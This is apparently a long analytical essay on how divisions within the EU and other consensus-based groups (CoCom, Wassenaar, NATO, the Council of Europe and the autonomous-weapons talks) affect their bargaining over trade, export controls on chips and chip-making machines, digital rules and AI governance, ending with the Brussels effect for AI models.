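In aviation, European governments negotiated air routes separately, and most rejected the Commission's request to take over the negotiations. The United States signed an "open skies" agreement with the Netherlands in 1992, then turned to other small countries whose airlines needed transatlantic passengers. Britain, France and Germany initially opposed liberalisation but came under pressure as traffic moved to their neighbours. In 1995 the Commission asked six small states not to sign and threatened them with court action. By the time governments gave the Commission a limited mandate in 1996, the Americans already had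 much of what they wanted.

The cases suggest that an outsider gains most when a bloc's members may sign separately. Majority voting helped Europe when it wanted something from the United States, while a veto helped Europe, or at least France, when the United States was the one asking.

### Why unity is sometimes not enough

Later research has not found a simple link between a bloc's internal cohesiveness (how far members hold and present one position) and its external effectiveness (how far it gets what it wants). Heldt and Meunier (2014), in *Speaking with a Single Voice*, introduced a collection of studies of the EU on topics from trade to foreign policy. In some of the studies, cohesiveness made the EU more effective, while in others it made no difference or made the EU less effective. Heldt and Meunier attribute the variation to the international context, including how bargaining power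 is distributed and which policy is at stake.

Heldt compared two trade negotiations in which the EU was united. It did well with Mexico, which had much less bargaining power, but unity was not enough in the Doha round of world trade talks, where others could match its power. Jagdhuber and Kaunert (2017) report in *One mandate, many voices?* that research on EU foreign policy has also found unity insufficient against much stronger opponents. Bargaining power comes partly from having alternatives, because a country that can live without a deal has less reason to concede.

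How members reached their common position also matters. *In quest of a single European Union voice in the United Nations* (Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Galariotis, 2017) distinguishes positions that members shared from the start from those they reached by hard bargaining. A hard-won compromise is useful for defending a position, since changing one part could undo the whole package, but it is a poor opening offer because the negotiator cannot adapt it. In the paper's case study, members largely agreed that the EU should have stronger speaking rights in the UN General Assembly. The EU spoke with one voice in both its attempts to get them, but the first failed in September 2010 and the second succeeded in May 2011.

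Even an EU with one position can therefore lose. Division caused a particular defeat if a united EU would have held out. Otherwise, the EU lost because it had no comparable means of retaliating, or because it could have held out but thought doing so would be too damaging.

### Carbon charges for foreign airlines

Companies in the EU's emissions trading system need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 1 January 2012 the system covered every flight to or from an EU airport, including the part over foreign territory or open sea. Airlines received most of their permits free, so the charge was a few euros on a long-haul ticket.

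American airlines challenged the law and lost at the Court of Justice in December 2011. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to comply without government permission. Officials from more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, then met in Moscow to draw up possible reprisals. In March the parent company of Airbus said China was holding up orders for 45 long-haul aircraft worth about $12 billion. Airbus and several airlines warned the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, where Airbus has its main factories, that the dispute threatened jobs. Meanwhile, Congress was working on a bill that would let the American government forbid its airlines to pay.

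On 12 November 2012 Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, announced that the EU would "stop the clock" for a year on flights to and from countries outside Europe. The official reason was to give the UN's aviation body time to agree on a worldwide scheme. The following April, China ordered 60 Airbus planes during a visit by the French president.

The Commission then proposed charging at least for the part of each long flight that crossed European airspace. Britain, France and Germany opposed this, and in 2014 the EU limited the charges to flights within Europe. In 2016 the UN body agreed on a milder scheme, in which airlines compensate only for growth in their emissions. The EU repeatedly extended its exemption for all other flights.

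The EU retreated mainly because enforcing the law risked a trade war with most of its largest partners over a small charge. Even a united EU would have faced that risk if it had fined the airlines or banned them from its airports. The EU had a common law and a court judgment in its favour, and no member had refused to apply the law. Division probably affected how far it retreated, because China had aimed at an industry concentrated in four countries with about half of the EU's population. If each member had held a veto, one strict government could have kept the law in force, but it would also have had to answer to the others for the reprisals.

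### Solar panels from China

In September 2012 the Commission began investigating whether Chinese companies were selling solar panels in the EU at unfairly low prices. It was the largest case of its kind, covering about €21 billion of imports a year. On 4 June 2013 the Commission announced provisional duties of 11.8%, which were to rise to an average of 47.6% in August unless the two sides settled.

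China had already been lobbying EU member governments. Its premier, Li Keqiang, visited Berlin in late May, and Chancellor Angela Merkel said Germany would do what it could to avoid permanent duties on Chinese solar panels. German companies sold cars to China, and some sold the machines that made the panels. More than half of the EU's governments told the Commission they opposed the duties, while France and Italy supported them. Karel De Gucht, the trade commissioner, accused China of putting pressure on individual members. The day after he announced the duties, China opened an investigation into European wine, which threatened France and Italy but hardly affected Germany.

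De Gucht's threat was also limited in time, because the Commission could impose provisional duties by itself for only up to six months, after which a simple majority of governments could refuse to make them permanent. The Chinese had good reason to expect such a majority. The two sides settled in late July. Participating Chinese companies promised not to sell below €0.56 per watt and could then export up to 7 gigawatts a year without duties. The European manufacturers who had complained thought the price far too low and went to court.

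Division within the EU decided its dispute with China over solar panels. The EU was by far the largest customer for Chinese panels, so it was not the weaker side. A united EU might have chosen a similar settlement, because many governments worried about the cost to European installers, but China could not have counted on the duties lapsing in December.

In 2014 the EU replaced this voting rule, and under the new one Germany failed to stop the tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024.

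### Chips for some members and not others

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on exports of advanced chips for training AI models. It sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could get the chips almost without limit, while countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. Most countries fell in between, each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced processors up to 2027, apart from small orders and sales to approved companies.

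Ten EU members were in the favoured group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, faced the limits. A company could plan a very large data centre in Germany but not necessarily in neighbouring Poland.

The Commission objected the same day, arguing that European buyers posed no security risk and that the EU should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also protested. The ten favoured states had less at stake, although none of them had asked for the division.

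On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, had campaigned hard against it.

The United States could divide the EU in this way because European companies had no comparable supplier at home. The EU's best possible source of leverage was the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, but these were subject mainly to Dutch export licensing. The withdrawal of the tiers owed more to American companies and a change of president than to European unity. In August 2025 the EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security requirements for them. The EU's members ended up with equal access because no tiers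 remained, but Washington could draw new ones.

### Tariff threats over EU digital rules

The longest test of European unity is the dispute with the second Trump administration over digital rules. It concerns both the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may treat competitors and customers. Küsters (2026) notes in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* that six of the seven companies the latter covers are American.

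The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, listed Washington's main demands in July 2025: that European governments give up their digital taxes and drop the Digital Markets Act, and that the EU weaken the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (CER 2025). The Commission insisted that its laws were not up for negotiation, according to Agence Europe's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*. But press reports of planned concessions alarmed start-up associations in Germany, France and Italy, which wrote to von der Leyen in protest. The German association warned against "horse-trading" (heise online, *Suspension of the DMA?*).

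In July 2025 Trump and von der Leyen agreed on a 15% ceiling for American tariffs on most EU goods. A joint statement in August left the two digital laws alone, but the EU promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". It also promised not to introduce the network fees that European telecoms operators want large content companies to pay, according to Velliet's *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (2026). Within days Trump threatened new tariffs or export controls against countries whose digital rules and taxes "attack" American companies (The Irish Times, *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels*, 2025). In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States would deal with its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium once the EU found a "balanced approach" to the rules (Euronews).

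Governments disagreed about how hard to fight over tariffs. Merz pressed for a quick and simple deal because German carmakers were losing money every week, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, also wanted to avoid escalation. Ireland warned against retaliatory measures on American digital services. France wanted a tougher line, and its then prime minister, François Bayrou, called the July agreement a "submission". A government that wanted a fast deal did not necessarily want weaker digital laws. In late August, at a meeting with Merz, Macron said that American measures against those laws would be coercion and call for a European response.

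### Delayed fines and national retreats

The more important split may have been inside the Commission, which enforces the two digital laws against the largest companies. Velliet writes that the Commission delayed its April 2025 fines on Apple and Meta, €700 million in total, as trade talks were about to start. In September the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up a €2.95 billion fine on Google against the advice of Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner. The Commission eventually issued all of these fines, and fined X in December.

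Küsters tried to measure the effect by counting official documents about the Digital Markets Act. The Commission published more of them after Trump's inauguration, but formal enforcement decisions fell from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. He does not regard the drop as proof of political pressure, since the database is incomplete and the law was past its busy first months. The comparison probably exaggerates the drop because the earlier period included March 2024, when the Commission opened five investigations at once. Writing in June 2026, Küsters also cited reports that commissioners had held back a fine on Google over its search results. The Commission issued a fine the following month.

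American pressure worked better against single countries. France gave up a plan to raise its 3% digital tax after pressure from Congress and the administration, Velliet reports. In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the law that would have applied the Digital Services Act in Poland, using American arguments about censorship. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital tax altogether, Feng Difan (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a similar threat against every EU country planning a new digital tax.

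Those threats were possible because the EU had failed to agree on a common tax. The United States can charge different duties on goods from different EU countries, so it could punish France without penalising its neighbours. An EU-wide tax would have been harder to attack in this way, though the United States could still have singled out French wine.

Outside the EU, Canada gave up its digital tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain, bargaining alone, appears to have given in to many American demands, according to CER. But it also obtained a basic tariff of 10%, lower than the EU's 15%. The United States usually reports a trade surplus with Britain and a large deficit with the EU, so the difference in tariffs is weak evidence about the value of negotiating alone.

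### The Google fine of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 members of Congress urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the two EU digital laws (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act after finding that it favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

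The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Google fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). On 24 July Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs in response to foreign practices he considers unfair. He wrote that the EU would pay "a very big price" (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump says U.S. to launch EU probe over ‘illegal’ Google fine*, 2026).

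On 25 November the administration proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under the same section, in a separate case about excess manufacturing capacity. The rate matches the ceiling agreed in 2025, and a hearing will follow on 25 January 2027, according to Feng's later report. A Commission spokesperson rejected the idea that Europe was a source of overcapacity.

The European Parliament has constrained EU negotiators somewhat as Congress constrains American ones. It attached conditions to the trade deal, which lapses in December 2029 and can be suspended if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that the Parliament had moderated these conditions, which Schelling would have advised against doing in public.

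The EU made most of its concessions because it depended on the United States. Its exporters rely on American customers, and during the negotiations its governments relied on American weapons and support for Ukraine's defence. A more united EU would have faced the same problems. Division made the EU's threat of retaliation less credible, and it mattered more for the national taxes, where the United States could deal with one government at a time. The two common digital laws survived because changing them would have required a new EU law.

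Outsiders can also gain from disagreements they did not cause. In June 2026 governments were still split over a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules, and several wanted the plan to go further (Newman and Tar, 2026, *EU governments remain divided over plans to simplify digital rules*). In the terms of the three-government example, some members already wanted 20 or 60, and American pressure only had to help them form a majority. Velliet finds it hard to separate American influence from the EU's own priorities in the November 2025 proposals, which included the delay to the AI Act.

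The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have the same enforcement weakness as the Digital Markets Act, because the European Commission both decides on fines and negotiates tariffs on cars and steel. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, Washington will be deciding at the same time how high to set tariffs on European goods.

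## How do alliances and treaty bodies that decide by consensus control dangerous technology?

In most groups that control weapons and sensitive technology, members agree by consensus on a list of goods or a set of principles, which each government then applies at home. These groups have no court like the EU's. Western governments controlled their exports to the Soviet bloc this way for 45 years.

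### CoCom and its lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1949. Its members wanted to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies, and soon from China. It rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear equipment, and civilian goods with military uses, now called dual-use goods. Members had to agree unanimously to change a list. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed an exception, which any other member could block, so the veto on exceptions favoured control.

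The United States could formally have blocked every attempt to shorten CoCom's embargo lists, but an ally that thought them too long could stop applying them. In 1957 Britain dropped CoCom's extra restrictions on trade with China, and most other members followed. A 1951 American law let the president cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents preferred to excuse their allies.

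Members kept to the controls more strictly when they feared the Soviet Union more. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, requests for exceptions rose to more than a thousand a year, and the United States made the most. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, members largely stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

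Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control systems. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter and so harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict.

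A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They took the case seriously only in 1987, after American officials pressed them with evidence of their own.

CoCom could not impose penalties. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products. Congress passed a milder law in 1988. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and excluded their parent companies from American government contracts. Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing inspectors.

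Neither government had meant to break the embargo. Japan broke it through neglect, because its officials checked exporters' paperwork lightly and had little wish to find problems. Norwegian investigators later reported that companies in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales, so the United States punished only two of the offenders. The military damage is disputed because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

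The American response worked because Toshiba needed American customers and Japan accepted that a breach had occurred. American pressure on allies had failed in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. CoCom had not agreed to that ban. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months.

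### The Wassenaar Arrangement with Russia inside

CoCom closed in March 1994 because the enemy it was built to contain no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member. The members still agree on common lists by consensus but, unlike CoCom members, they cannot veto one another's sales. Each government decides on its own licences and tells the others about certain refusals, and about sales it approves after another member has refused a similar one.

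After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia became the main target of the other members' export controls while remaining a member itself. The others could not expel Russia without its consent, and Western governments say it has since blocked most substantive additions to the lists. The existing lists remain in force, but they are increasingly out of date because they mostly cover technology from before 2022.

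Western governments bypassed the veto by writing the blocked items into national law. Spain did so in 2023, and Britain, France, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States followed in 2024, with similar rules on quantum computers and equipment for making the most advanced chips. As a reward, the United States lets exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

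Matching national lists let willing governments act, but these governments chose different start dates, and the wording of their lists can diverge over time. Members such as India, South Africa and Turkey have no obligation to copy the lists.

Differing national controls were awkward for the EU, which has a common list of dual-use goods that it had normally copied from Wassenaar and similar groups. EU law lets a government require a licence to export an item on another member's national list, but does not oblige it to do so. In September 2025 the Commission added many of the items blocked at Wassenaar to the common list, and the change took effect that November. The EU adopts the list under its trade powers, so no single member could have stopped the change, but each government still decides which export licences to grant.

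### Machines that make chips

The most valuable dual-use goods of recent years are the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept these machines from China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers could still buy the next-best type, immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon.

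In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and American chip-making equipment to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers feared that foreign rivals would take their customers, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July 2023, and Dutch rules on more advanced immersion lithography machines took effect that September.

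The controls had several gaps:

- **Time.** Chinese companies used the months between the announcement and the deadline to stock up, and ASML could still ship under existing licences until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and to about half in early 2024.
- **Older models.** The first Dutch rules left out two older immersion machines that can also produce fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer several times. The United States began to restrict them from abroad in October 2023, and the Dutch took over the licensing a year later.
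- **Servicing.** ASML could go on maintaining and repairing machines that Chinese factories already owned.

A US House committee calculated in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest makers of chipmaking tools in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. American companies made a large share of those sales, so the figure is also evidence of gaps in US rules.

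The Dutch government wanted other EU members to adopt the same policy, because a country that acts alone exposes itself to Chinese retaliation. The Commission proposed closer coordination in January 2024, but national governments were reluctant to give up control over licences. The EU added some chip-making equipment to its common list in 2025, more than two years after the Dutch acted.

Congress is considering a more forceful approach. The MATCH Act would make allies align their controls on chip-making equipment with American ones or face American restrictions, and it would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

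On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a US bill that would restrict ASML. He warned that the bill could end ASML's business in China, where the company expects to make about 20% of this year's sales. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article relaying Reuters, reports that he is working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill and that countermeasures are possible.

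Supporters want to attach the equipment bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress expects to take up this month. On 3 December the chair of the Senate's banking committee backed a group of measures on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but it is unclear whether they include the equipment bill. The dispute resembles the pipeline quarrel more than the Toshiba case, because the Dutch have broken no agreed rule. American pressure has also brought Germany and France behind a Dutch position on ASML, which the Commission could not do in 2024.

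### NATO and the silence procedure

NATO often reaches consensus through a silence procedure. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the alliance adopts it if no government objects by then. If a government objects, which is called breaking silence, talks resume. The procedure favours agreement because a doubtful government has to object alone and on the record.

In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium objected to NATO plans to defend Turkey if the coming war in Iraq spread. The other members moved the question to a committee in which France did not take part, and Germany and Belgium dropped their objections within a week. Even under consensus rules, a majority can sometimes get around an objector by moving the decision to a body that does not include it.

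In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the requirement that people be able to switch off or disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles closely follow those the American defence department adopted in 2020, which probably made agreement easier. NATO revised the strategy in 2024 to address generative AI and plan shared testing.

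NATO governments said that the AI they develop and consider deploying would follow these principles. They did not agree to report on their progress, let others inspect their systems or meet a deadline. A review board created in 2022 gives advice and was asked to design a certification standard, but it cannot examine a member's weapons. Nobody outside the defence ministries can say which of the 32 members apply the principles. NATO has more control over what it buys for its own headquarters, such as the Palantir targeting and planning software it acquired in 2025.

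### The 2% pledge

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO members that spent less than 2% of their national income on defence agreed to "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. NATO publishes each member's figure every year, so the gap between the pledge and its implementation can be measured.

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
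| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members at 2% or more | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 10 | about 20 | 31 |

NATO revises its estimates, so counts for the same year differ slightly between editions, and the counts for 2024 differ by several countries. Membership also grew from 28 to 32. Iceland, which has no army, is the only member missing from the 2025 figure.

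For eight years the pledge had little visible effect. Spending rose briefly as a share of the allies' economies in 2020, but partly because the pandemic shrank those economies. Donald Trump threatened and scolded the allies in his first term, but most still missed the target in 2021.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed this. Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, went far beyond 2%, and Germany created a special fund of €100 billion. American pressure probably mattered more for Belgium, Italy and Spain, which reached 2% only in 2025, after Trump had returned to office and demanded 5%. Italy got there partly by counting spending it had previously left out.

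In June 2025 the NATO allies agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, including 3.5% for core defence. Spain refused to go beyond about 2.1%. To keep consensus, the drafters changed "we commit" to "Allies commit", which let Spain claim that the sentence did not cover it. The other allies gave up little by accepting the change, but one large member now openly rejects the 3.5% target.

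NATO's published figures on defence spending let voters, journalists and American presidents see which members were behind, though the figures did not force anyone to pay. Once governments became frightened, they knew what to aim for. NATO has no comparable figure for AI, such as the share of military AI systems that have passed a common test.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe finished its AI convention in May 2024. Its 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The organisation's rules allowed a vote by two-thirds majority, but the negotiators worked by consensus. Although the non-members had no vote, they had influence because the Europeans wanted a treaty that the United States, home to the largest AI companies, would sign.

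The hardest question was whether the convention should bind private companies. The EU wanted it to, but the United States and several others did not. The final text applies the duties fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must declare whether it will apply the same duties to other companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. A government can therefore join without passing a law for its AI industry.

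The drafters also made the convention optional for activities that protect national security and left out national defence altogether. The convention bans no use of AI and only requires each party to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A conference of the parties will review how governments apply the convention, but it cannot fine them.

The EU, Britain, the United States and seven others signed the convention on its opening day in September 2024, and several more, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed since. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Because the EU signed for its 27 countries, those three will have to be non-EU countries, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025.

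The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but his successor is unlikely to follow through. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in November 2025 the American delegation at the UN voted against a mild resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The negotiators had weakened the convention to win an American signature, and one election took away most of that signature's value. The EU lost less than it might have, because the AI Act already binds companies in Europe.

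### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

Votes in the UN General Assembly are not binding, but no state has a veto there, so they show how widely states support regulation. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). EU members have been divided even in these votes. Austria put forward the 2024 resolution, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, all on NATO's eastern flank, abstained (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty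 negotiations*, 2024). A year later, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta were the only EU countries among the sponsors named in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The allies are also divided over nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to call for human control over AI in nuclear command systems. France, Britain, the United States, Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations.

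In September 2026 the convention's parties agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. A review conference in November was to decide what to do with it. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Ireland, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

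Positions reported in Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) show that some of the 50 were ready to accept less by the time the conference opened on 16 November.

| Government | Member of | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Ireland | EU | Negotiate binding rules |
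| Belgium | EU and NATO | Negotiate binding rules |
| France | EU and NATO | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | EU and NATO | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Britain, Turkey | NATO | Resisted binding rules |
| United States | NATO | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the EU, out of the formal meetings. The other participants continued informally.

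*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the week. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with news agency reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, objectors had put the main parts of the text in square brackets, which mark disputed words, and had offered "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". During Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called only for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

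The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to receive a report from government experts in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 states had supported binding rules. Citing a Brazilian diplomat, Stanciuc reports that countries such as Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The Swiss chair thought the deal was a significant achievement, while a pro-treaty diplomat found it disappointing but said that it "could have been much worse".

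Division among the Europeans did not decide the outcome. If all 27 EU countries had demanded a treaty together, Russia could still have blocked the word "negotiate", and the United States was also opposed. The division did make retreat easier, since France and Germany had already proposed weaker alternatives before the final night. Division would matter more if the supporters left the convention and wrote their own treaty, as campaigners now urge, because its effect would depend on how many European armies joined.

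### A ban that consensus did produce

In 1995, the parties to the same convention, working under the same rule, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states, including Russia, China and the United States, have since accepted the ban. No army depended on such lasers, the United States cancelled a laser weapon programme at about the same time, and armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The parties could agree without a common enemy or a powerful enforcer because the ban covered a single type of weapon that nobody wanted very much.

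CoCom required far more of its members, who gave up sales that their companies wanted. It lasted because they shared an enemy and the United States could offer the others money, soldiers and a huge market. American dominance helped most when it was used to enforce controls the allies had accepted. Long lists of controlled goods were harder to enforce, and in 1990 the members agreed to replace the list of civilian goods with a much shorter "core list" that they were more willing to enforce.

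Chip-making equipment is still suited to this kind of control. A few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of it, and a lithography machine fills a room and needs regular repairs from its maker. But the allies do not fear China as they feared the Soviet Union, and ASML alone could lose billions of euros in yearly sales. Trained AI models would be harder to control because they are files, and export licensing cannot stop a model from spreading after one copy gets out.

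## Can a divided bloc still set rules for others through its market?

Alliances and treaty bodies can control dangerous technology only as far as their members consent. The EU can also influence outsiders by setting the terms on which companies may sell to its 450 million people. A company that changes a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of the EU's standards through its market the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) described how this happened in fields from competition law and privacy to health and the environment, and argued that other states could do little to prevent it. Many commentators at the time thought the EU was becoming irrelevant because it could not speak with one voice. But the Brussels effect requires the members to agree only when they pass the law.

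### Bradford's five conditions

For a bloc to set rules for others through its market, that market must be so large that companies would rather comply than leave. The bloc must also have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers to write rules and punish those who break them. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones too. Finally, the rules must apply to something companies cannot move elsewhere, such as Europe's shoppers. Strict financial rules can fail this last condition because a bank can move its capital out of their reach.

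The last condition is that making several versions of a product costs more than making one version that meets the strictest standard. This explains why companies follow one rule worldwide in some fields and exploit differences between countries' rules in others.

Lawyers call the effect of EU rules abroad *de facto* when companies choose to change their products worldwide, and *de jure* when foreign legislatures copy the rules. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* one, because a company that already complies everywhere loses little if its own government adopts the EU's rule, and it gains if competitors at home then have to follow.

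Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the copying of EU laws from their direct application abroad. An American company that sells AI in Europe is legally required to follow the AI Act there. Bradford's Brussels effect begins when the company voluntarily gives customers in Texas the same protection.

Other scholars thought market size explained only part of the EU's influence abroad. David Bach and Abraham Newman argued in *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy* (2007) that it also depends on the EU's ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules, so a large market with weak regulators would have little influence. In *Market Power Europe* (2012), Chad Damro added competition between interest groups to the explanation. European companies that must obey a costly rule want foreign rivals to face the same cost, so they press the EU to extend the rule abroad, while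 others lobby against doing so. Damro treated this internal disagreement as a normal part of how the EU exports its rules.

### One rule or 27

An example with invented numbers shows why the EU needs a single rule more than it needs agreement among its members. A company earns 100 a year in the EU. Maintaining a separate European version of its product would cost 25 a year. Selling the European version everywhere would cost 15, because the product would reach other markets later and do slightly less. The company therefore sells the European version worldwide.

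If the rule required only extra documents, a European set of documents might cost 2, so the company would write them for Europe alone.

Now suppose each government wrote its own rule. Germany, with about a quarter of the EU's economy, would be worth about 25 to the company and might still persuade it to change the product everywhere. Austria would be worth about 3, and the company would rather leave.

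Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, attributes the EU's earlier success with digital rules largely to the size of the single market and the political feasibility of one framework for all members. He thinks the effect is weaker in AI, where the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls and Europe is "increasingly reduced to a collection of individual states". This describes European industrial policy fairly but fits the AI Act less well, because the Act is one law for all 27 countries, even if they enforce it unevenly.

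### Do AI models fit the theory?

The EU's rules for the most capable models are strict by international comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no developer at the frontier, so it excludes the United States and China. Of these 20 jurisdictions, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Developers can't avoid this requirement by training their models outside the EU.

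European consumers can't move out of the law's reach, but a company can withhold a product from them. How much the company loses by doing so depends on what else it could do with its resources. A developer short of computing power loses less by skipping Europe for a few months, because it can sell the same capacity elsewhere.

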